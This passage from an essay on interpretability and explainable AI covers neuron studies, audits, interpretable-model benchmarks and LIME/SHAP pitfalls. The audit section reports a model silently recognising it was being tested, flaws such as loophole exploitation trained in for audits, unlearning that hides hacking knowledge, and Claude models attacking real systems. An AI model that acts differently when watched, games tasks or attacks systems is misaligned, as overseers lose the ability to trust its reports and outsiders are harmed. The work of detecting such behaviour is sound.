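*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote, provided firmer measurements in November. It studied a related Qwen model, in which specialised groups of neurons called experts handle different inputs. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish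 passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when a question is about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and when it is about the Bible, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact.

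Even if all this is right, a person could not follow a large model's decisions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the Goodfire measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who spent one second on each neuron would need about 79 hours for a single word. In Lipton's terms, language models are nowhere near simulatable, although the new findings suggest they may be largely decomposable, since people can state what many of their parts mean.

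It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to the models that institutions are most likely to buy. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished designs, but thinks it likely that at least some of the techniques do.

### Inspecting models before release and after incidents

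Developers already use these methods to look for particular problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several other teams then tried to find the flaw, and more than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A newer method describes internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the original activity.

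Anthropic used this method when it assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although it had not written so. Amodei says that behaviour cannot provide this kind of information, and it affects how far the test results can be trusted. But training rewards the descriptions for helping to reconstruct the activity, not for being true, so a fluent description may be wrong. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

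Single neurons can also help auditors discover hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into models, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits DeepMind's experience with autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. In most cases the training appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, though an ordinary test would have shown only that the model gave wrong answers.

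Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not mention, and finding out why it happened. For instance, the team has helped investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems.

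In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet that a true MRI for AI would exist within five to ten years. Twenty months later, the interpretability teams at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned from complete understanding towards narrower questions, partly out of urgency, because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Anyone who wants complete understanding before relying on powerful AI will probably wait a long time, and companies are already selling these systems to hospitals, banks and governments.

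### Why a complete account may stay out of reach

Some obstacles may remain however good the tools become. To explain a decision by its mechanism, researchers usually look for a small circuit that can produce the same output by itself. The simplest way to find the smallest such circuit is to try every combination of the network's parts. A network with 60 parts has 2⁶⁰ combinations, which would take about 37 years to check at a billion a second. With 70 parts, it would take over 37,000 years.

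Cleverer methods can skip many combinations, but Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the search, including the one for the smallest circuit behind a single output, are at least NP-hard. No method can solve every case of these problems quickly unless P equals NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. Several ways of approximating the answer are just as hard.

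These results concern the worst case, and real neural networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. CORELS usually finds the best rule list within minutes, even though that search is also intractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues also identified an easier goal, which is to find a circuit that is enough to produce the output and contains at least one part it cannot do without. No law can sensibly require the smallest complete explanation of a network's decision, because a company may be unable to find it or to prove that it has found it.

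A more awkward problem is that the search may have several right answers. Suppose a lender's network has two groups of units, A and B, that have each learned the loan card from the first section. The network refuses an applicant if either group's total reaches 3. The applicant with two late payments and a high debt ratio scores 4 in both groups. One researcher deletes group B, sees that the network still refuses her, and reports that group A is the circuit behind the decision. Another deletes group A and reports group B. Both researchers have found a circuit that is sufficient by itself, but have left out half of what the network did.

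An intervention can also mislead them. If the first researcher removes the late payments from group A only, that group's total falls to 2, but group B still gives 4 and the network still refuses the loan. She might conclude that the late payments made no difference, when the applicant would have got the loan without them. Anyone could have found this out by removing them from the applicant's file and running the network again.

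In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, and found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations that fitted equally well. Large models probably also allow several explanations of the same behaviour, since Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined.

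Researchers do not agree on what should count as a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of, and that the confusion comes from questions that look like technical details. This matters in law because the Court of Justice requires an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. If two experts can explain the same refusal differently and both explanations pass every available test, a judge has no obvious way to decide which one describes the procedure.

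### What a regulator or institution could ask for now

The most realistic demand is that developers search for a particular problem. If a language model is used for hiring, a regulator could require its developer to test whether the model internally represents an applicant's ethnicity, whether altering that representation changes the ranking, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Existing probes and interventions can address all three questions, and another team can check the results.

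The value of a clean result depends on how often the search detects flaws that exist. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden flaw, and the search detects the flaw half the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the flaw and the search misses 10 of them. It also clears the 80 sound models, so 10 of the 90 it clears, or 11 per cent, are still flawed. If it detected the flaw 90 per cent of the time, 2 of the 82 models it cleared, or about 2 per cent, would be flawed. Developers should therefore have to report how often their method finds flaws that another team has planted, as in Anthropic's exercise, because a clean result is hardly evidence without that number.

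No one can give a full account of a single decision by a large language model. The best published traces explain parts of selected answers, and nobody has shown that the parts they leave out are unimportant. A law requiring a full account would in effect ban these models from the decisions it covered. Lawmakers might reasonably want such a ban for bail or benefits decisions, but they would do better to enact it openly than to require an account that companies could only pretend to provide.

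Amodei himself opposes mandatory inspections for now, because it is unclear what a law should require companies to do. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. That position was fair in April 2025, but the narrower searches have since become specific enough for a regulator to ask for some of them by name, at least where a model will help decide who gets a job or a treatment.

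Such a requirement would have to fall mainly on developers. A bank that rents a language model over the internet usually sees only the text that goes in and comes out, so it cannot run a probe or suppress an internal feature. It can ask for the developer's test results when it signs the contract, or choose an open model whose internal activity its own auditors can examine.

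## Does a model that people can follow predict less well?

Nobody can fully explain even one decision by a large neural network, so an institution that wants decisions it can understand has to use a simpler model. Rudin and the advocates of testing disagree about how much less accurate the simpler model will be.

Rudin says that interpretability need not reduce accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, such as loan files, and that the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models is often insignificant when the data are well prepared. She adds that reviewers often reject papers reporting little or no gain in performance, so published comparisons make the differences look larger than they are.

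Her critics say the loss is real in some of the tasks that matter most. London argues that even a slightly less accurate diagnostic model means missed diagnoses. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are likely to lose accuracy on tasks dominated by high-order interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on several others at once. Both sides could be right about different tasks.

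### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This supports Rudin's claim as she states it, but it doesn't rule out a loss of performance on particular datasets.

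Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and likewise found that neither kind of model consistently predicted better. Additive models were competitive especially on smaller datasets. However, for years the strongest rival to additive models on tabular data was boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

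### Which interpretable method to try

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It compared them only with one another, so its results cannot show how much predictive accuracy, if any, an institution loses by avoiding black boxes.

On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the explainable boosting machine and a method that searches for a mathematical formula to fit the data consistently performed best. The explainable boosting machine is a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it.

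Most high-stakes decisions have yes-or-no outcomes, so this matters for Rudin's proposed rule. A company that tried one decision tree and got poor results has not shown that every interpretable model would do badly, so a regulator would have to specify several methods to try.

### What a place on the leaderboard means

The best evidence on tables comes from a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks, and ran 16 models on them. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, it should win on this share of datasets:

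1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. With tuning, and with several versions of each model combined, the 2025 results included these:

| Model | Elo rating | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

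LightGBM's lead of 240 points over the explainable boosting machine means that it should win on about 80 per cent of datasets, but a win counts the same whatever the margin. The last column shows the size of the difference as improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's. If the explainable boosting machine's error is 100, the best model's is 85.6 on average, which would put LightGBM's at about 93. LightGBM's error is therefore roughly 7 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's.

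Results vary widely between tasks around that average. The next table reports AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays (or the equivalent for other outcomes). Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| What the model predicts | Linear model | Explainable boosting machine | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
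| Serious trouble repaying (150,000 borrowers) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default (30,000 customers) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Repayment of home equity credit (10,459) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit risk (1,000) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients (71,518) | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Whether an employee gets access to a resource (32,769) | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
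| Whether a driver accepts a coupon (12,684) | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the four credit datasets, the explainable boosting machine was within 0.01 of the best model, and on the German data the gap was smaller than the normal variation between test runs. It predicted bankruptcy among Polish companies slightly better than the leading boosted trees. It did much worse on the coupon and employee-access data, and worse still on physical measurements such as the noise from an aircraft wing, where its typical error was 1.9 decibels and the best model's was 1.1. This fits the argument from noisy outcomes, since physical measurements are much more regular than borrowers' lives.

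There are exceptions in high-stakes fields too. On 1,014 records about health risks in pregnancy, the best model's error was 27 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for credit, but a hospital cannot assume it holds for its own task.

Two aspects of the leaderboard favour readable models. Erickson and colleagues average several versions of every model, and a single set of readable curves might do slightly worse. They also did not test scorecards or short rule lists. Rudin and colleagues point out that a scorecard is a special case of an additive model, so it can at best match the most accurate additive model on the training data. On the other hand, nobody improved the input variables by hand, which careful developers often do to make simple models competitive.

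### Pretrained models for tables

Since 2025, the strongest rivals to models that people can follow have been pretrained tabular models. These are neural networks that have already learned from a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives such a model a table of past borrowers and a new applicant's file, and it predicts immediately, without training on the lender's data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) put the company's newest models at the top of the TabArena leaderboard in September, ahead of models from Google and LG. The basic version has a rating of 1866, compared with 1404 for the best boosted trees, so it should beat them on about 93 per cent of datasets. Its average improvability is 7.0 per cent and theirs is 16.4 per cent, so its error is about 10 per cent lower.

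Ratings shift as new models are added, so these numbers are not comparable with those from 2025. Prior Labs also did not list explainable boosting machines or linear models. But boosted trees used to beat the readable models and are now far behind the leaders, so the average gap in accuracy between readable models and the best models has probably grown. It is less clear whether the gap has grown much for credit, because better software cannot remove the noise in who repays.

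TabArena also leaves out tasks where the future may differ from the past, which is the usual situation for a lender. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which required predictions for later periods or for new groups, such as the patients of another hospital. Pretrained models did well with up to 100,000 rows of training data but predicted less accurately than well-tuned traditional methods on larger or grouped datasets. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed but not closed these gaps.

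Pretrained models are even harder to follow than boosted trees. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters. Its prediction for one applicant also depends on the records of all past borrowers in the table, so the lender has no fixed rule it could print out.

Researchers have tried to make such models interpretable in several ways. In 2024, David Rundel and colleagues adapted after-the-fact explanation methods to an early TabPFN. These methods require less computation because the model can be rerun without a feature and doesn't need retraining, but it remains a black box. Andreas Mueller and colleagues took a more promising approach that year with GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model. People cannot follow how the network produces the curves, but they can read them and check every decision against them. GAMformer was about as accurate as other additive models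 and has the same difficulty with complex interactions.

*XNNTab* (2025) instead trains an ordinary neural network on the table, uses a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into features that people can label, and adds these features up. On seven datasets it did about as well as an ordinary neural network, but it scored lower than boosted trees on six, by 0.4 to 6.4 points out of 100. The labels only approximate what the network computes, so XNNTab is harder to check than a set of curves.

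### Images, text and case files

Interpretable image models are usually somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced an interpretable network for identifying birds that was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they based it on.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested another design, the concept bottleneck, in 2020. Their network first estimates features that people have named, such as wing colour, and then bases its answer on those alone. This raised the error rate in identifying birds from about 17 per cent to between 20 and 24 per cent, depending on the training method. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, it did as well as an ordinary network. A doctor can correct a wrongly estimated feature and see the answer change. But somebody has to label the features in thousands of training images, and people still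 can't follow how the network gets from pixels to features.

For text, the simplest readable model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It ignores word order, so it can confuse "repaid the loan but lost the job" with "lost the loan but repaid the job". Chung-En Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model with a concept bottleneck could also classify texts about as accurately as a black box. But classifying short texts is much easier than judging a welfare claim from 60 pages of letters and notes.

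For files like that, an agency could have a language model fill in a form with, say, 20 questions and then apply a readable rule to the answers. Officials could check each answer against the file. The rule would leave out any fact the form didn't ask about, and in an unusual case that fact may be the most important one. Researchers have far less evidence on how much this approach reduces accuracy than they have for tables.

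### What a small loss means for 10,000 applicants

The credit card results can be turned into decisions. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 applicants would default, and that the lender refuses the 2,000 whom its model rates as riskiest. If the scores of defaulters and repayers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the AUC values give these results:

| Model | AUC | Defaulters refused | Good borrowers refused |
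|---|---|---|---|
| Best black box | 0.788 | 989 | 1,011 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.784 | 979 | 1,021 |
| Linear model | 0.745 | 881 | 1,119 |

For every 10,000 applicants, the explainable boosting machine makes 20 more mistakes than the black box, because it accepts 10 more people who default and refuses 10 more who would have repaid. The linear model makes 216 more. For this lender, the choice between the two readable models matters about ten times as much as the choice between the better one and the black box.

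*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. A gap of about that size can still matter, since the linear model here catches 89 per cent as many defaulters as the black box and so lets through 108 more.

The lender should weigh those 20 mistakes against the ones it could find by reading the model. Suppose it used to give extra help to customers in financial difficulty, and most of them repaid. A model trained on those records would associate past difficulty with lower risk, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma. If the lender has since ended the help, the model might approve 60 people per 10,000 who will now default. The pattern would look accurate in tests on the old records, but an analyst looking at the curves would probably question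 it. Correcting it would prevent three times as many mistakes as the readable model adds.

If the analyst finds nothing wrong, nothing offsets the 20 extra mistakes. The lender could also build a readable model just to look for such problems, then fix the data and use the black box. That would be a reasonable compromise for credit, although the black box might have other errors that the readable model doesn't.

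### A comparison that would settle it

No benchmark can determine which model a particular institution should use. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with simple models, then trying more complex ones and measuring the improvement at each step. The institution should try several interpretable methods, tune them as carefully as the black box, and let people who know the field correct the interpretable models before the final test. That test should meet the standards that advocates of testing already set, such as using new local cases and reporting results separately for each group. It should also count mistakes at the threshold the institution will apply.

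The comparison also needs enough cases. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many people. Suppose the lender's two models disagree about 400 of the 10,000 applicants, and the black box is right on 210 of those and the readable model on 190. The black box then makes 20 fewer mistakes, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size. The lender would need about 40,000 applicants with known outcomes before the expected difference was twice the typical chance variation. Many lenders and most hospitals have far fewer, so under Rudin's rule they would struggle to show that a slightly better black box was better.

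Before the test, the institution should decide how many extra mistakes it would accept in exchange for a model that people can read, and which kind of mistake it considers worse. A lender might accept 20 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions. A hospital screening for cancer might not accept even 5 if they were missed tumours, which would give it good reason to use the black box.

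## Can an explanation made afterwards be true to the model?

An institution that has good reason to keep a black-box model must still explain its decisions, and it will usually use software that generates explanations afterwards. European law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, so a plausible explanation is not enough. The main methods all compute what they are defined to compute, but this is often not what the person affected wants to know.

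### LIME

LIME imitates a black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model that sorts cases into classes. The program makes altered copies of a person's file, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the outputs. It looks for the sum that minimises:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

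Here z is one of the copies, f(z) is the black box's output for it, and g(z) is the imitation's. The weight π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the real file. The user decides how fast it shrinks and how many features g may use.

Suppose a lender runs LIME on the loan card, which outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. The applicant has two marks against her, one for late payments and one for debt. LIME can make four versions of her file, with both marks, either one, or neither, and the card refuses only the version with both. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each mark a weight of 0.5, subtracts 0.25, and is wrong by 0.25 on every version. If the version with neither mark counts for almost nothing, each mark gets a weight of about 1 and the sum fits the other three versions almost perfectly. Changing how much LIME counts one version therefore doubles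 the weights, even though the card and the applicant stay the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box behaves irregularly even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it. They add that the program can measure how badly the sum fits and report this to the user. A lender that sent the applicant only the two weights would leave out this measure, which she needs to judge them.

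### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features, in a method called SHAP. The program starts with a comparison file and replaces its entries with the applicant's, one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. It then averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which it could make the replacements:

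φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features other than i. v(S) is the model's output when the values of the features in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the comparison file. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

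Suppose we compare our applicant with one who has no marks. If the program inserts her late payments first, the score rises from 0 to 2 and she is still accepted. Adding her debt raises the score to 4 and she is refused, so the whole refusal counts as debt's contribution. If the program inserts debt before late payments, the refusal counts as the contribution of late payments. Time in the job is the same in both files, so it contributes nothing. Averaged over all orders, late payments and debt each contribute one half.

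If the comparison applicant already has high debt, her score is 2, and inserting our applicant's late payments produces a refusal in either order. Replacing her debt with our applicant's has no effect because both are high. The explanation now attributes the refusal entirely to late payments, although neither the card nor our applicant has changed.

SHAP usually averages over many comparison files. The last two rows of this table use the same made-up customers as the earlier reason-code example. In both rows, late payments and high debt are assumed to occur independently among all applicants, none of whom is new to the job.

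| Comparison | Share of late payments | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no marks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Applicant with high debt only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Applicant with late payments only | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| People who only just passed | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All applicants | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The lender could truthfully name either factor as the main one. Each answer is correct for its own comparison, so an attribution that doesn't state the comparison is incomplete.

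Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output among the features has three attractive properties. The shares add up to the difference between the output and the comparison, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. This is a good argument for the formula, but the proof takes the treatment of absent features as given, so it doesn't establish which comparison a lender should use.

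The method also runs the model on mixtures of different people's data. If a model took income and debt payments as separate inputs, the method might combine one person's income of $2,000 a month with another's payments of $4,000. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* warns that models can behave unpredictably on such unrealistic combinations, and that the explanation software gives no sign of this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes giving each group a single joint attribution instead, which would suit features such as income and rent.

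Exact calculation requires much more computation as features are added. Three features have 8 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so programs for larger models usually have to estimate the shares or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

### Anchors and saliency maps

Ribeiro and his colleagues later proposed anchors, which are rules that keep the decision fixed. An anchor's precision is the share of people matching the rule who get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all people who match it. Among the applicants in the table's last row, the rule "late payments and high debt" has a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 8 per cent. "Late payments" alone covers 40 per cent of applicants, but the lender refuses only a fifth of them. The program searches for a rule that covers as many people as possible while meeting a required precision, such as 95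 per cent.

Saliency maps, the usual method for images, shade the pixels that most influenced the output, for instance on an X-ray. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Gradients work badly for models whose output changes in steps. On the loan card, cutting the applicant's debt ratio from 42 to 41.9 per cent doesn't change the output, so the gradient for debt is zero, even though her debt was decisive.

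### Saliency maps for networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrawing the maps at each stage. A faithful map should change greatly, since the network no longer recognises anything.

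Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed when the model's weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In maps from two other methods, a person could still make out the bird in the photograph, although the randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

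In a further test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise meaningless answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. If a hospital's maps looked the same for a network trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, they could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A hospital should therefore run such tests on the kind of images it uses. Failing is more informative than passing, because a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it, and researchers generally have no correct map to compare it with.

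### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

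The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 features. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the identity and rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both divided each picture into the same large regions, so how much the methods disagree depends partly on what counts as a feature.

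Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. A single method produced five different attributions for the loan card, all correct. But people have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, 14 participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. When the researchers showed participants conflicting explanations, a common reason for choosing one was that it matched their intuition. This is risky because explanations are most valuable when a model has learned something nobody expected, such as the pattern that made asthma look protective.

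*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could reduce confusion for developers, but two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model.

### Why an attribution may not tell people what to change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution from SHAP, or from Integrated Gradients, a similar method for neural networks, is not a safe guide to what would happen if the feature changed. People often read it as one. A model with only one feature is enough to show why this is unsafe. Suppose two lenders estimate the risk of default from income, and an applicant earns $30,000.

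| Income | Risk, lender A | Risk, lender B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (the applicant) | 60% | 60% |
| $35,000 | 50% | 70% |
| $50,000 (the comparison) | 40% | 40% |

Both lenders would tell her that her income added 20 percentage points to her risk, compared with someone who earns $50,000. But a raise to $35,000 would lower her risk with lender A and increase it with lender B. The attributions are the same because they must add up to the difference between her risk and the other person's, which doesn't depend on how each lender rates the incomes in between.

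The theorem covers every method whose shares add up in this way and which treats each feature of an additive model separately. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain property near a person's file, such as rising with income. If the model could have any of a wide range of shapes, then in the worst case:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the property when it is present, and specificity is the chance of reporting it absent when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

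A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

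The theorem means that a lender shouldn't use attributions to advise someone on what to change, though the attributions still correctly divide up the difference from the comparison. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

A simple alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. For models whose output never changes faster than their inputs, the researchers calculated how many runs this takes. Their formula implies that five random changes are enough to detect sensitivity to one feature more than 90 per cent of the time, if the feature may vary by 5 per cent and the output would move by at least 1 per cent. For ten features changing together, the number rises to about 20,000. A lender can easily run a small credit model that many times, but the applicant can't run it unless somebody gives her access.

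### What the recipient knows about the model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask when an explanation allows any certain conclusion about how a model treats other cases. They imagine listing every model a lender might be using, given what a loan applicant knows, and crossing out those that would have decided her case differently. An explanation is informative if it then rules out some further pattern of decisions on other people's applications.

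If the applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree of unknown size, a SHAP explanation rules out nothing. A sufficiently large tree could give her the same Shapley values and treat any finite list of other applicants in any way. No finite number of additional explanations would help. The same explanation becomes informative if she knows that the tree applies at most five tests before each decision.

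The other methods are also informative only under certain conditions. Gradients are informative only if the recipient knows that the model cannot change direction too abruptly. An anchor with 100 per cent precision is informative for trees of any size, but one with lower precision is uninformative if tree size is unlimited. A counterfactual explanation gives the outcome for one hypothetical file, but nothing certain about similar files unless the lender can guarantee that no file closer to the applicant's would have succeeded.

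This standard is demanding and differs from faithfulness. In an additive model, Shapley values match what each feature contributed, relative to that feature's average contribution. Yet Günther and colleagues count these values as uninformative if the model's curves can be arbitrarily complex, because nothing certain about anyone else's score follows from them. This may not matter to an applicant who only wants to know how her own score arose, but it should matter to one who plans to act on the explanation, since she will apply again with a slightly different file.

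The result also shows how a lender can give its explanations some value without publishing its decision tree. Every model in use has a definite size, so the lender can disclose the tree's maximum depth.

### Institutions with an interest in the answer

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that after-the-fact explanations have various uses in cooperative settings but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones. A setting is cooperative if everyone wants the same thing, as in debugging, scientific research and, to some extent, medical diagnosis. A developer looking for a bug, for example, wants the most revealing explanation. Decisions about loans, jobs, university places and bail are adversarial because the institution gains by making its decision look beyond dispute. A lender that expects a complaint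 may therefore prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

The lender can influence the explanation without lying, because it chooses the method, the settings and the comparison, and nobody who sees only the result can tell why it chose them. If late payments are easier to defend than debt, it can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, so that the explanation cites late payments. Researchers have also shown that institutions can make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent.

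Bordt and colleagues think that having an outside examiner check the explanations would achieve little. An examiner with limited access can confirm only that an explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with enough access to do more could test the model's decisions directly and wouldn't need the explanations. They conclude that anyone who uses a black box has considerable discretion, and that a society unwilling to allow this should require models that people can follow.

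They are right that lenders are currently free to choose, but the law could take much of that freedom away. A regulator could name the method, the settings and the comparison group for each kind of decision, and require lenders to use them for every applicant. This would stop a lender from picking whichever comparison suited it after seeing the case, though it wouldn't show that the required comparison was the best one.

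### Reasons that guarantee the decision

The computer scientist João Marques-Silva and his colleagues have developed explanations that need no comparison. Each is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever else the file contains, and removing any fact would break the guarantee. This amounts to an anchor that holds for every possible file.

A program can find such a set for the loan card by trying to drop each fact in turn. If time in the job could be anything, the applicant's score would be 4 or 5 and the lender would still refuse her, so the program drops that fact. If her debt could also be anything, her score might be only 2, so the program keeps debt. It keeps late payments for the same reason. Two late payments and a debt ratio above 40 per cent therefore lead to a refusal whatever else is true, and this result does not depend on any choice of neighbourhood or baseline.

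The lender still has some choice if there are several such sets. An applicant with all three marks has three such sets, since any two marks are enough for a refusal. The lender could report whichever pair it liked, but every pair would be a true reason, and a regulator could require it to report all of them.

Each step requires proof that no possible file breaks the guarantee. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion files, and 300 allow more files than there are atoms in the observable universe. Reasoning programs can rule out many files at once, and the proof is easy when the model is a single decision tree. It is hard in the worst case for neural networks and large collections of trees, and nobody can produce it for a large language model. The set of features can also be correct but too long for an applicant to use, for example when it takes 80 of a model's several hundred features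 to guarantee a refusal.

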